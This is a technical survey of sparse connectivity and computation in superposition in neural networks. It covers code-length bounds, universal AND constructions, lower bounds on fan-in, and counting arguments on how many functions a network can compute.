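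In one of Kane and Nelson's constructions, each feature connects to s neurons at random, with random signs and weights of size 1/√s. They also showed that the connections needn't be random if the code is somewhat longer and no two features share more than order s²/m neurons, which is about as many as two random sets of s neurons would share. Choosing the connections then becomes a problem about error-correcting codes, where each feature's set of neurons is a codeword. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (2021) notes that the code length in the two constructions is both sufficient and necessary for them, up to constants.

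If δ is of order 1/n², the guarantee holds for all pairs of features at once, and their overlaps are of order ε. For a linear readout to work on every k-sparse input, the overlaps must be about ε/k. Replacing ε with ε/k gives a width of order k² log n/ε², as for dense codes, but a code length of only order k log n/ε. The fan-in falls from n for dense codes to order εn/k.

Other constructions can't do much better. Nelson and Nguyễn proved that any code in which all overlaps are at most ε needs a code length of at least order

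ε⁻¹ log n / log(m/log n)

as long as the layer is narrower than the number of features by a factor of about log(1/ε). They also point out that the best codes built from codewords have only non-negative entries, so negative weights don't allow substantially shorter codes. An earlier lower bound in *A Sparse Johnson--Lindenstrauss Transform* (2010), by Dasgupta, Kumar and Sarlós, was weaker and covered only certain random constructions.

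These lower bounds on code length apply to overlaps between the encoder's own columns, but they don't automatically apply to a separate readout. Garg and colleagues constructed codes in which all the encoder's columns are nearly parallel, yet a different set of readout directions still recovers every feature.

The table converts the code lengths into fan-ins, using r = ns/m. Entries are orders of magnitude for a fixed tolerance or distortion, and all guarantees hold for every k-sparse input.

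| Guarantee | Width m | Code length s | Fan-in r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, dense code | k log(n/k) | k log(n/k) | n |
| Basis pursuit, expander code | k log(n/k) | log(n/k) | n/k |
| RIP at the narrowest width | k log(n/k) | at least k log(n/k) | at least a constant share of n |
| Linear readout, dense code | k² log n | k² log n | n |
| Linear readout, sparse signed code | k² log n | k log n | n/k |

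For the linear readout, a dense code uses far more connections than necessary. At a packing ratio of n/m, the sparse signed code still needs a fan-in of order (n/m) · k log n, while an expander code with basis pursuit needs only order (n/m) · log(n/k).

### Packing codewords into 50 neurons

Order-of-magnitude bounds are of little use for small layers, where constants matter. We can get exact numbers for a simple family of codes in which every feature uses exactly s neurons, each with a weight of 1/√s. The overlap of two features is the number of neurons they share, divided by s. If two features may share at most one neuron, no overlap exceeds 1/s.

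How many features fit? Consider the features that connect to one particular neuron. They already share that neuron, so they can't share any other, and each of them needs s − 1 of the remaining m − 1 neurons for itself. The neuron's fan-in is therefore at most (m − 1)/(s − 1), rounded down. Multiplying by m neurons and dividing by s connections per feature gives a case of Johnson's bound from coding theory:

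n ≤ ⌊(m/s) · ⌊(m − 1)/(s − 1)⌋⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The table applies it to m = 50, the width of a trained toy network discussed later.

| Code length s | Largest overlap | Largest possible fan-in | Most features | Features per neuron | Active features a threshold can always identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/3 | 24 | 400 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 16 | 200 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 12 | 120 | 2.4 | 4 |
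| 6 | 1/6 | 9 | 75 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 1/7 | 8 | 57 | 1.14 | 6 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 7 | 43 | 0.86 | 7 |

The last column assumes binary features and a readout along each feature's own direction. An active feature's readout is at least 1, while k active features raise an inactive feature's readout to at most k/s. A threshold just below 1 therefore always separates them if k is smaller than s. Each additional active feature requires one more connection per feature. The benefit of packing disappears when s is about √m (at s = 8 for a width of 50), which fits the k² widths of Garg and colleagues.

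Johnson's bound is an upper limit, but codes can come close to it. For s = 7, suppose 49 of the neurons form a 7 × 7 grid and each feature is a straight line that wraps around at the edges. There are 56 such lines, compared with the bound of 57. Each line contains seven neurons, and no two lines share more than one.

### Tolerance, code length and signs

If the overlap between two features can be at most ε and the code length s is below 1/ε, no two features can share a neuron. With equal positive weights, sharing even one neuron produces an overlap of 1/s, which is more than ε. Each feature therefore needs s neurons of its own, and a layer of m neurons holds at most m/s features, which is fewer than one feature per neuron whenever codes are longer than one neuron.

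Signed weights of equal size relax this only slightly. Two features can share two neurons if their signs agree on one and disagree on the other, because the contributions cancel. But every overlap is still a whole number divided by s, so any overlap smaller than 1/s must be zero. If all overlaps must be that small, the directions are all perpendicular, and the layer can hold at most m features, or one per neuron instead of 1/s.

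With equal weight sizes, packing above one feature per neuron therefore requires s ≥ 1/ε. Since n/m = r/s, this gives a direct limit for a layer with a fan-in cap of r:

n/m ≤ εr

At a tolerance of 1/4, a fan-in of 4 or less rules out superposition, and a fan-in of 16 allows at most four features per neuron.

Weights of unequal size can exceed this limit. The six lines that connect opposite corners of an icosahedron give six directions in three dimensions. In suitable axes, each direction has only two non-zero entries, in the ratio 1 : 1.618 (the golden ratio). Every pair overlaps by 0.447 in absolute value, which equals the Welch bound and is below the 1/2 that two equal weights would produce. With s = 2 and r = 4, this code holds two features per neuron, while the limit for equal weights at the same tolerance is one. Nelson and Nguyễn proved a general bound that limits this gain. If n is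 more than 20 ln(1/(2ε)) times m, then s must be at least 1/(4ε).

Connecting each feature to more neurons can also allow more features at the same tolerance, because features may then share more neurons. With s = 8 neurons per feature and a tolerance of 1/4, two features can share two neurons, and the corresponding Johnson bound for m = 50 allows 350 features. A combinatorial design called the inversive plane of order 7 reaches this bound exactly, with a fan-in of 56 features per neuron. With s = 4, the limit at this tolerance is 200 features, with a fan-in of 16.

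A connection cap reverses this ranking. If each neuron may read only 16 features, a code of length 8 holds at most 50 × 16/8 = 100 features, and the shorter code holds up to 200. So at a fixed width and a fixed limit on overlap, a cap of 16 connections lowers the largest number of features from at least 350 to at most 200. (This applies to equal positive weights, and longer codes without a cap might exceed 350.)

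### Every input or most inputs

A guarantee for every k-sparse input has to cover the worst possible combination of active features, which may almost never occur. Vompa proved that a width of order k log n is enough for a linear readout to work with high probability on a given set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same scaling for ReLU readouts of randomly active features.

Short codes behave differently under these two standards. In one kind of random code, each feature connects to s of the m neurons with random signs and weights of size 1/√s. Two features share s²/m neurons on average, and each shared neuron adds +1/s or −1/s to their overlap. The average squared overlap is therefore (s²/m) · (1/s²) = 1/m for any code length s. With k active features, the average squared interference in a reading is about k/m.

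The code length does affect how often large errors occur. The estimates below are for 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, with ten binary features active at random. The average squared interference is 0.01 in every row.

| Code length s | Average fan-in r | Chance that a reading is off by 1/2 or more | Expected number of such readings per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.02% | 2 |
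| 30 | 300 | 0.0005% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 (dense) | 10,000 | 0.00006% | 0.006 |

At a code length of 1, interference is rare but complete when it occurs, and about 100 features are misread on a typical input with ten active features. At a code length of 30, about one input in twenty has a misread feature, although each neuron reads only 3% of the features. More generally, standard tail bounds for sums of random signs imply that a code length of order log n/ε and a width of order k log n/ε² suffice to keep all the readings within ε on most inputs. Guaranteeing this for every input requires both the code length and the width to be larger by a factor of about k.

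The benefit of considering only typical inputs disappears if each feature has a single connection. Nelson and Nguyễn proved that random matrices with one non-zero entry per column need at least order d² rows to preserve, up to a constant factor, the length of every combination of a fixed set of d directions. This is because, as in the birthday problem, two active features are likely to share a neuron even when there are far fewer active features than neurons. If 40 randomly chosen features are active in a layer of 1,000 neurons, the chance that at least two of them are on the same neuron is above one half.

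## Does computing every pairwise AND require neurons with many inputs?

Computing puts more demands on a layer's connections than storing does, because a neuron cannot combine two inputs if it receives only one of them. The standard test is a task called universal AND. Its inputs are n binary features, of which at most k are active at once, and a thousand features form 499,500 pairs. A linear readout of the layer's m neurons must give the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise.

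If each input feature has its own unit, each neuron must have at least about n/√m inputs, so a cap on fan-in limits how many ANDs the neurons can share. However, a neuron needs only very few direct connections if the inputs are themselves in dense superposition, because each connection carries information about many features.

### Why a linear readout of the inputs is not enough

Suppose a readout of features a and b is the sum of one number that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. Then its values when both features are active and when neither is active have the same sum as its values when only a and only b are active. For the correct AND values, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The readout's four errors must together account for this difference of 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or larger in absolute value.

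The readout (a + b)/2 − 1/4 reaches this limit. It gives −1/4 if neither feature is active, 1/4 if one is, and 3/4 if both are.

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the online post in which universal AND first appeared, explains why an error of 1/4 is too large for further computation. If a later layer has to compute the sum of a∧b and c∧d, where ∧ means AND, adding the two linear readouts gives (a + b + c + d)/2 − 1/2. This expression doesn't depend on how the features are paired, so it equals 1/2 both when only a and b are active, though the correct sum is 1, and when only a and c are active, though the correct sum is 0.

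A threshold would solve the problem for a single pair. Shi and colleagues point out that a threshold at 1/2 makes any Boolean readout exact if the readout's error is below 1/2. The linear readout above meets that condition. But each pair would then need its own threshold, which means 499,500 non-linear units for a thousand inputs, and universal AND is meant to avoid using that many.

### The sparse construction

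A network with one neuron per pair computes every AND exactly, with a fan-in of two and no superposition. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows that far fewer neurons are enough if each one helps compute the ANDs of many pairs.

Their construction connects each neuron to each input at random, with probability

c = log²n/√m

Every connection has weight 1 and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron's activation is therefore ReLU(number of its inputs that are active − 1), which is 0 for zero or one active inputs, 1 for two and 2 for three. The readout for a∧b averages the activations of all neurons that connect to both a and b. On average there are c²m = log⁴n such neurons.

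If only a and b are active, each of these neurons has an activation of exactly 1, and so does the average. If only a is active, all of them are silent. Errors come from other active inputs that happen to connect to the same neurons:

| Active inputs | Correct value | Source of the error | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and k − 2 others | 1 | Neurons that read a, b and one of the others | (k − 2)c |
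| a or b, and k − 1 others | 0 | Neurons that read a, b and one of the others | (k − 1)c |
| k others, but not a or b | 0 | Neurons that read a, b and at least two of the others | About k(k − 1)c²/2 |

In the top row, for example, a third active input adds 1 to the activation of every shared neuron it reaches. It reaches a fraction c of them, so it raises the average by about c. All the errors are overestimates, since other inputs can only add to a neuron's activation.

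These are averages, so the proof also has to rule out unlucky pairs. When the expected overlaps between random sets of connections are large enough, the actual overlaps rarely differ much from them. Hänni and colleagues make the failure probability so small that its total over all pairs, all triples and, for a fixed k, all possible inputs is still negligible. At least one choice of connections therefore works for every k-sparse input. According to Shi and colleagues, this requires a width of order log⁸n/ε² for a tolerance of ε.

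The logarithms matter in practice. For a million inputs, Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸n is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. That is a twentieth of the number of pairs but 25,000 times the number of inputs, before accounting for constants and the tolerance.

### How sparse can the connections be?

The fraction of inputs that each neuron reads becomes small as the layer gets wider. But the fan-in is

r ≈ cn = n·log²n/√m

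which grows with the number of inputs. At the narrowest width in the theorem, c is ε/log²n, so each neuron still reads a nearly constant share of all inputs. With as many neurons as inputs, the fan-in is √n·log²n.

The reason not to use fewer connections is that pairs begin to lose their shared neurons. The following figures are calculated here for 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and three active inputs, with the connection probability chosen freely instead of by the formula:

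| Connection probability | Average fan-in | Neurons shared by a pair | Pairs with no shared neuron | Average error, both active | Average error, one active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | About 184,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 20 | 4 | About 9,100 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | None expected | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 | None expected | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The error columns include only pairs that share a neuron. Fewer connections reduce the average error for these pairs but make the errors more uneven. A third active input that reaches one of a pair's shared neurons changes the reading by 0.25 if the pair shares four neurons, but by only 0.04 if it shares 25. A fan-in of about 50 therefore works well here, while a fan-in of 10 leaves more than a third of all pairs unreadable.

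Whether the 5% layer is accurate depends on how error is measured. Its squared error, summed over all 499,500 outputs, is roughly 200. A readout that always outputs zero misses the three true ANDs but has a squared error of only 3. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* defends limiting the error on each output individually, on the grounds that the value of a particular AND must be unambiguous for later computation to use it. Training a network on squared error is unlikely to produce this construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on universal AND and found a fully dense circuit instead.

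### A lower bound on fan-in

The 1/4 argument also gives a lower bound on the number of connections in any one-layer solution. The derivation of this bound is this report's own and assumes that each input feature has its own unit.

If no neuron receives both a and b as inputs, then with all other inputs off, each neuron's activation depends on at most one of them. Any linear readout of the layer is therefore a function of a plus a function of b, and it differs from a∧b by at least 1/4 for one or more of the four combinations of a and b values. This is true for any weights, biases and activation function.

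For a tolerance below 1/4, every pair must therefore share at least one neuron. A neuron with fan-in r covers r(r − 1)/2 pairs, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to cover, so

m·r(r − 1) ≥ n(n − 1)

The fan-in must be at least about n/√m. The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses a fan-in log²n times this bound, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Covering every pair once is necessary but usually not sufficient. If one neuron reads a, b and c, its activation is the same for a∧b as for a∧c, and other neurons have to tell the two apart. With the neurons and averaging readout of Hänni and colleagues, this gives a stronger bound. Suppose a and b share t neurons, one of which also reads c. When a and c are active, that neuron has an activation of at least 1, and the reading of a∧b is at least 1/t instead of 0. Provided every neuron reads at least three inputs, each pair needs at least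 1/ε shared neurons, and therefore

m·r(r − 1) ≥ n(n − 1)/ε

For 1,000 inputs, the two bounds give:

| Fan-in | Fewest neurons to cover every pair | Connections in that layer | Fewest neurons with the averaging readout and a tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 999,000 | 499,500 (one per pair, no error) |
| 10 | 11,100 | 111,000 | 111,000 |
| 32 | 1,008 | 32,256 | 10,071 |
| 100 | 101 | 10,100 | 1,010 |

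At a fixed width m, capping fan-in at r limits the layer to about r√m inputs, so halving the cap roughly halves the maximum number of inputs and quarters the maximum number of ANDs. The number of ANDs per neuron is at most r(r − 1)/2, or ε times that with the averaging readout, where ε is the tolerance. With that readout, a tolerance of 0.1 and a fan-in of 5 give a limit of one AND per neuron, which is no better than giving each pair its own neuron.

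At a fixed number of connections, width matters for computing every pairwise AND, although it doesn't for storage at a given code length. The layer needs at least n(n − 1)/(r − 1) connections to cover every pair, where r is the fan-in of each neuron. The number of pairs a neuron covers grows with the square of its fan-in, so spreading the same connections over more neurons with a smaller fan-in covers fewer pairs.

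The inversive plane of order 7, the combinatorial design that stored 350 features in 50 neurons, also gives a layer that meets the stronger bound exactly. The roles are reversed, with 50 inputs and 350 neurons that each have a fan-in of 8. Any three inputs share exactly one neuron, and any two share eight. If two inputs are active, every reading is within 1/8 of the correct value. The layer makes all 1,225 pairwise ANDs readable, or 3.5 per neuron.

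### What the bound assumes

Universal AND requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs. If a network needs only some of these ANDs, only those pairs have to share a neuron. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, covering all pairs requires a fan-in of at least 33, while covering 10,000 chosen pairs requires at least 5 by the same counting argument. If the chosen pairs have no inputs in common, 500 neurons with two inputs each can compute their ANDs exactly without superposition.

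ANDs of more inputs need denser connections. To compute every AND of t inputs, Hänni and colleagues raise the connection probability to log²n/m^(1/t) and lower the bias to −(t − 1), so that a neuron responds only when t of its inputs are active. The lower bound on fan-in also rises. If no neuron is connected to all t inputs of an AND, the error is at least 1/2ᵗ, and an error below that requires a fan-in of at least about n/m^(1/t). With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, computing every three-way AND requires at least 48 inputs per neuron, compared with 11 for every pairwise AND.

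The bound also applies only to a single layer. In a deeper network, a and b can reach a common neuron through intermediate units, so with two layers and a fan-in of 10, a neuron can depend on 100 features. The network still has to keep those features distinguishable as they pass through the intermediate units. A bound on connections for general tasks needs a different method, such as the parameter-counting arguments in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit).

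### Random dense layers

Hänni and colleagues proved that, without a cap on connections, random Gaussian weights and no bias are enough to make every pairwise AND readable from the layer. The readout for a∧b adds the activations of neurons whose weights from a and b have the same sign and subtracts those of neurons whose weights have opposite signs.

The principle is easiest to see with weights of +1 and −1, each equally likely, and no other active inputs:

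| Weights from a and b | Sign in the readout | Activation, only a active | Activation, both active |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | + | 1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | − | 1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | − | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 |
| Average readout | | 0 | 1/2 |

Multiplying the readout by 2 gives the correct AND. A finite layer has only roughly equal numbers of each kind of neuron, so there is a random error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For fixed k, the width needed is of order 1/ε², up to logarithms.

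Other active inputs weaken the signal. With one more active input, the average for a true AND falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so a fixed multiplier is wrong if the number of active inputs varies. The theorem's assumption that all input vectors have nearly the same length avoids this problem. Hänni and colleagues also describe two additional layers that first bring the inputs to a common length.

Removing connections from such a layer gives the same fan-in as before. Suppose each connection survives with probability c and the readout uses only the neurons that still read both inputs. About c²m neurons do, so the random error grows to about 1/(c√m). Ignoring constants and logarithms, keeping the error below ε requires a fan-in of about n/(ε√m). With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the dense layer has an error of about 0.01, and tolerating an error of 0.1 reduces the required fan-in from 1,000 to about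 100.

The result also affects how to interpret experiments on trained networks. Researchers often train a linear readout, called a probe, to test whether a network represents a property. Hänni and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both note that a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that the network uses it, since a probe can also succeed when the weights are random. A sparsely connected layer gives fewer such results by chance. With 1,000 aligned inputs, 1,000 neurons and a fan-in of 10, at most 9% of input pairs can share a neuron. For any other pair, no linear probe on the layer can read the AND with an error below 1/4 on every input.

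### Inputs already in superposition

The inputs to a layer inside a network may already be in superposition, with each feature spread over many units. A neuron that needs to respond to 50 particular features then can't just connect to 50 units. Hänni and colleagues first choose a sparse random table of which neuron should respond to which features, as before, and then set each neuron's input weights to the sum of the directions of its chosen features. In matrix form, the weights are the product of a sparse matrix and the transposed feature matrix.

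This product is usually dense. Suppose 10,000 features, each with a code length of 30, are represented in 1,000 units, and the computing layer also has 1,000 neurons. To cover all pairs, each neuron must respond to at least 317 features. The codes for those features have 9,510 non-zero entries in total, so the neuron has non-zero weights on almost all the units. With dense codes, every weight is non-zero, however sparse the original table is.

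Superposed inputs also limit how many features such a neuron can respond to. Let R be this number, and let the input and computing layers each have m units. Random feature directions overlap by about 1/√m, with either sign, so an active feature that the neuron should ignore adds R small errors, totaling about √(R/m). If this total isn't well below 1, the neuron fires when it shouldn't, so R must be much smaller than m. Covering all pairs of the n features requires R to be at least about n/√m. Both conditions can hold only if n is much smaller than m^(3/2), so the layer's width must exceed about n^(2/3).

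The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' published workshop paper gives the same exponent for superposed inputs, a width of order n^(2/3) up to logarithms. (The paper writes m for the number of features.) But the theorem for this task states a smaller width, of order √n/ε², which Shi and colleagues use in their survey. Neither figure is a limit on the task itself. The random dense layer also works on superposed inputs, where the number of features can be any fixed power of the width. It avoids the upper limit on R because its neurons can be active when a feature is absent. The readout cancels this unwanted activity by averaging over the whole layer.

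A layer that needs to compute only a chosen set of ANDs can use its connections more efficiently. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* assigns each chosen pair of features a random set of neurons that respond to both. A chosen pair then shares many more neurons than two random features would at the same density. With R limited to about m, the layer can compute about m² chosen ANDs, up to logarithmic factors.

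### Very few connections with densely coded inputs

For superposed inputs, the covering bound applies to the number of features that influence a neuron, which can be much larger than its number of connections. If every feature has a code length of m, a single unit carries information about all of them. An example worked out here shows that neurons with one connection each can then be enough for universal AND.

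Let D units store n binary features, with at most k active at once. Each active feature a adds σₐᵢ to the value xᵢ of unit i, where each σₐᵢ is +1 or −1, chosen at random in advance. The computing layer only has to produce xᵢ² for each unit. Since xᵢ is a whole number between −k and k, a weighted sum of 2k ReLU neurons and a constant can reproduce its square exactly. Each of these neurons takes input only from unit i.

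The square expands to

xᵢ² = (number of active features) + 2 Σ σ_cᵢ σ_dᵢ

where the sum includes every pair c, d of active features. To read a∧b, multiply each xᵢ² by σₐᵢσ_bᵢ, add up the results over all units and divide by 2D. If a and b are both active, their own term contributes exactly 1. Each remaining term is an average of D random signs, with a typical size of 1/√D for a single pair. A number of units of order k⁴ log n/ε² is enough to keep the total error below ε on every k-sparse input.

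With 10,000 features in 1,000 units and three features active, 6,000 neurons make about 50 million ANDs readable, with a typical error of about 0.07. *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* describes a related construction in which the neurons square their inputs directly. This construction is much more efficient than the post's ReLU construction, and each neuron needs at most two connections in suitable coordinates.

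The network still has dense connections, because the encoder connects each of the D units to all n features, and the readout is dense too. A cap that applies only to the computing layer therefore need not limit universal AND. If the cap applies to every layer and the inputs start on separate units, it limits how quickly the network can combine features.

### Error correction in deeper circuits

A network that computes ANDs of ANDs has to reuse approximate results, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues show that some minimum accuracy is necessary. In their example, the input is a point in a square, and two features record whether its horizontal and vertical coordinates are positive. Each feature is linearly separable, but no single ReLU layer of any width can make their AND linearly separable, because points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundaries, where a tiny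 change in the input flips the correct answer.

The solution is to place an error-correction layer after each computing layer. The correction layer assigns every feature a random set of about √(m/k) neurons, with random signs. It reads each feature approximately, adds the signed readings at each neuron and rounds the total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. A sum of eight ReLUs can do the rounding. If the accumulated error at a neuron is below 1/3, rounding removes it completely. Reading a feature from the new code then gives an error of order √(k/m), up to logarithmic factors, mostly because different active features sometimes share neurons.

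Here a smaller fan-in helps, because each feature a neuron reads adds its own error. Suppose a million neurons carry two million features, of which four are active. Each neuron reads about 1,000 features, with a typical error of 0.002 per feature. If the errors have random signs, they add up to about √1,000 × 0.002 = 0.06, which rounding removes. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to 2, and rounding would give the wrong number.

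The signs are a concern because they aren't random in the outputs of the sparse AND construction. The direction for a∧b consists of the neurons that take both a and b as inputs, all with positive weights, so two such directions can only overlap positively or not at all. ANDs that share a feature overlap more than others. Feeding these outputs directly into another layer of the same kind would therefore make interference add up instead of cancelling. The new random signs in the correction layer reduce this problem for the next layer, but the correction layer itself must still work despite the errors in its input.

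Hänni and colleagues state that alternating the two kinds of layer lets a network of width of order n^(2/3)k², up to logarithms, emulate a Boolean circuit with n values per layer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of n, but at most k values can be active at each step. Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. *Circuits in Superposition 2* replaces a related earlier multi-layer construction whose error calculations were wrong and whose errors grew too much from layer to layer.

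## How many functions can a network compute per connection?

Making the AND of every pair of features readable is a single fixed task, so the layer's connections don't need to encode which pairs matter. If a network must instead be able to compute any chosen list of functions, its parameters have to encode the list, and the number of functions it can compute is roughly proportional to its number of connections. A cap of r connections per neuron limits such a network to about r functions per neuron, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about r²/2 per neuron when the task is to compute every pair.

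### Counting the possible tasks

The order of a list of N pairwise ANDs determines which network output gives which AND. Adler and Shavit proved that if one architecture can compute any such list by changing only its parameters, then for almost all lists the parameters must take up at least order N log N bits.

Their proof counts the possible tasks. Two different lists give different outputs on some input, so they can't share the same parameters. There are fewer than 2ᴮ strings shorter than B bits, so an architecture that covers F different tasks needs about log₂F bits for nearly all of them. Even if the pairs are fixed, they can be listed in N! different orders, and

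log₂N! ≈ N log₂N − 1.44N

For 1,000 ANDs of 1,000 features, specifying which 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs are on the list takes about 10,400 bits. Specifying their order takes about 8,500 more, for a total of about 19 bits per AND.

The argument makes no assumptions about activation functions or connections. It also allows errors, as long as the network is correct on more than half of a test set. The test set contains one input for each listed pair, with only that pair's two features active. Adler and Shavit chose it because a short list leaves out most pairs of features, so a network that always outputs zeros would be almost perfect on a test set of all pairs. To handle errors, they use only orderings that differ on many test inputs, much as an error-correcting code uses only codewords that are far apart.

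The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The parameters then need about N log₂(n(n − 1)/(2N)) bits, where n is the number of features. This is still of order N log n for short lists, but only of order N if the list contains a fixed share of all pairs. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their sharpest bounds depend on ordered outputs. A later layer could adapt its weights to any order, but this would only move some of the description into that layer.

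### From bits to neurons

If the network has a fixed shape, a bound on bits implies a bound on neurons. With L layers of m neurons, each fully connected to the next, and b bits per weight, the weights hold L·b·m² bits. If L and b are constant, the width m must be at least of order √(N log N). For example, specifying the order of a million ANDs takes 18.5 million bits, so a network with two layers and 8-bit weights needs at least 1,075 neurons per layer. More layers or more precise weights would lower this number, so Shi and colleagues describe the result as applying to fixed-depth networks that can compute every task in a family.

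The bound also implies that a layer of m neurons can compute at most order m²/log m functions from such a family, whereas the number of features it can store grows exponentially with m if few are active at a time.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a layer with a width of order log⁸n can make all n(n − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs readable. Reading those ANDs takes a separate set of m weights for each one. Adler and Shavit's bound on neurons applies to networks whose outputs are also in superposition, which rules out a readout matrix that large.

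The bound also doesn't limit a network built for one particular function. It relies on most lists needing a long description, but a regular list can have a very short one. "Features 1 and 2, features 3 and 4, and so on" specifies any number of ANDs in one line, and so does "every pair". A short program could generate all the weights for either task. The network still needs enough connections to bring each pair of inputs together, but that requirement comes from the function itself, not from counting possible tasks.

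A trained language model also computes only one function. Adler and Shavit suggest that the bound could instead apply to its architecture before training. If almost every reordering of a training text of w words led to a sufficiently different function, the parameters would need at least order w log w bits. Adler and Shavit don't prove that reordering the text has this effect.

### A construction close to the bound

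Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any list of N pairwise ANDs, with inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition, provided that at most two features are active at a time. The networks have a width of order √N·log N and a constant number of layers. They use order N log²N parameters, and the average number of bits per parameter is constant. The width is within a factor of √(log N) of the lower bound.

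The basic version gives each AND its own output channel, a random set of order log N neurons. It works in four steps:

1. The network estimates each input feature by averaging the neurons in its code. The result is 1 for an active feature and close to 0 for an inactive one.
2. Both features of an AND send their values to every neuron in its channel. With a bias of −1 and a ReLU, these neurons respond only if both features are active.
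3. The network averages each channel, so that stray activity on a few neurons has little effect.
4. It writes the result to a new random code and rounds the activations to 0 or 1, which removes the remaining noise before the next layer.

The matrix for the first step and the matrix that routes features to channels are multiplied in advance into a single m × m matrix, and the same is done for the last two steps. The network therefore never has a separate unit for each feature or each AND.

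This version works if every feature appears in at most N^(1/4) of the ANDs. Each feature then sends its value to at most order N^(1/4) log N neurons, and two features share about log N neurons by chance, which is few enough for the averaging to work. If features appeared in many more ANDs, they would share too many neurons.

Features that appear in more than N^(1/4) ANDs need a different method. Each AND has only two inputs, so there can be at most 2N^(3/4) such features. Each one therefore gets a single random set of neurons for all its ANDs, as in the sparse universal-AND construction. Each neuron belongs to a given set with probability N^(−1/4), so any two sets share about log N neurons, which the network can use to compute the AND of the two features.

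ANDs that combine a common feature with a rare one are the hardest case. The network sends the rare feature only to neurons that its common partners use. Features that appear in more than √N ANDs would have too many partners, so the network gives them input codes that don't overlap. Two of these features active at once would still activate a large share of the neurons, so an extra neuron detects this and switches off the part of the network that computes the mixed ANDs. That neuron needs input from all of these features, up to about √N of them. With a tight cap on connections, several layers of neurons would have to replace it.

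Adler and Shavit's construction is exact, but only for very sparse inputs. Allowing up to k active features multiplies its width by order k·2ᵏ·log n. The width of Hänni and colleagues' circuit emulation grows with a larger power of the number of functions, N^(2/3), but only as k² in the number of active features. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Adler and Shavit's construction is narrower at ten active features only when there are more than about 10¹² functions.

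The tables that assign features to channels are sparse, but the matrices that the network uses are not. Newgas's description of this and related constructions as generally relying on sparse weights therefore fits only the tables. Adler and Shavit model each matrix entry as a constant times a sum of many rare 0/1 events that add up to 1 on average. Such a sum is zero about 37% of the time, so roughly 63% of the weights are non-zero and each neuron has a fan-in of more than half the width.

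### What a cap does to the limit

The counting argument also applies to sparsely connected layers, as the following calculation shows. A layer of m neurons with a fan-in of r has m·r connections. Describing a connection takes b bits for its value and at most about log₂m bits for its position. If only this layer's weights change from task to task, then

N log₂N ≲ m·r·(b + log₂m)

and therefore

N/m ≲ r·(b + log₂m)/log₂N

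If the number of functions N is at least the number of neurons m, then log₂m is no larger than log₂N. For 8-bit weights and more than 256 functions, the limit is therefore at most about 2r functions per neuron. Using several adjustable layers multiplies this limit by the number of layers.

We can compare a dense layer and a capped layer with the same number of connections on the task of computing any ordered list of pairwise ANDs of 10,000 features. There are about 50 million pairs, so each AND takes about 25.6 bits to specify. All other weights stay fixed in both layers.

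| | Dense layer | Capped layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Units in the previous layer | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Fan-in | 1,000 | 100 |
| Connections | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits for the 8-bit values | 8 million | 8 million |
| Bits for the positions | 0 | 8 million |
| Most ANDs in the list | 313,000 | 627,000 |
| ANDs per neuron | 313 | 63 |
| ANDs per connection | 0.31 | 0.63 |

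(The positions take about 8 bits per connection instead of log₂10,000 ≈ 13 because the order of a neuron's inputs doesn't matter.)

With the same number of connections, the capped layer has a higher information limit because the choice of connections also stores information. But its limit per neuron is about five times lower. For universal AND with one unit per input feature, lowering the fan-in from 1,000 to 100 would reduce the number of pairs a neuron can cover by a factor of 100.

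These are upper limits, and a layer may not reach them. For some tasks, though, a few layers can compute a number of functions per neuron almost proportional to r. If the features fall into groups and no AND combines features from different groups, each group can have its own dense block of r neurons. By Adler and Shavit's construction, a block can compute order r²/log²r ANDs, so the whole network computes order r/log²r per neuron. An arbitrary list of ANDs would combine features from different blocks, and the network would need more connections or layers to bring those features together.

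Adler and Shavit point out that their bound also limits compression. Removing connections, rounding weights or training a smaller network to imitate a larger one can't reduce the network's description below order N log N bits if the compressed architecture must still handle the whole family of tasks.

### Channels in trained networks

Adler and Shavit's construction shows that such networks exist, but not that training produces them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for output channels in small trained networks. They call the pattern feature channel coding because the inputs of a function share a code that maps them to the same neurons.

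One example network, with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output, was trained to output true if at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND. Among neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights. One AND used a channel of six neurons and another used four, and one neuron was used for four different ANDs.

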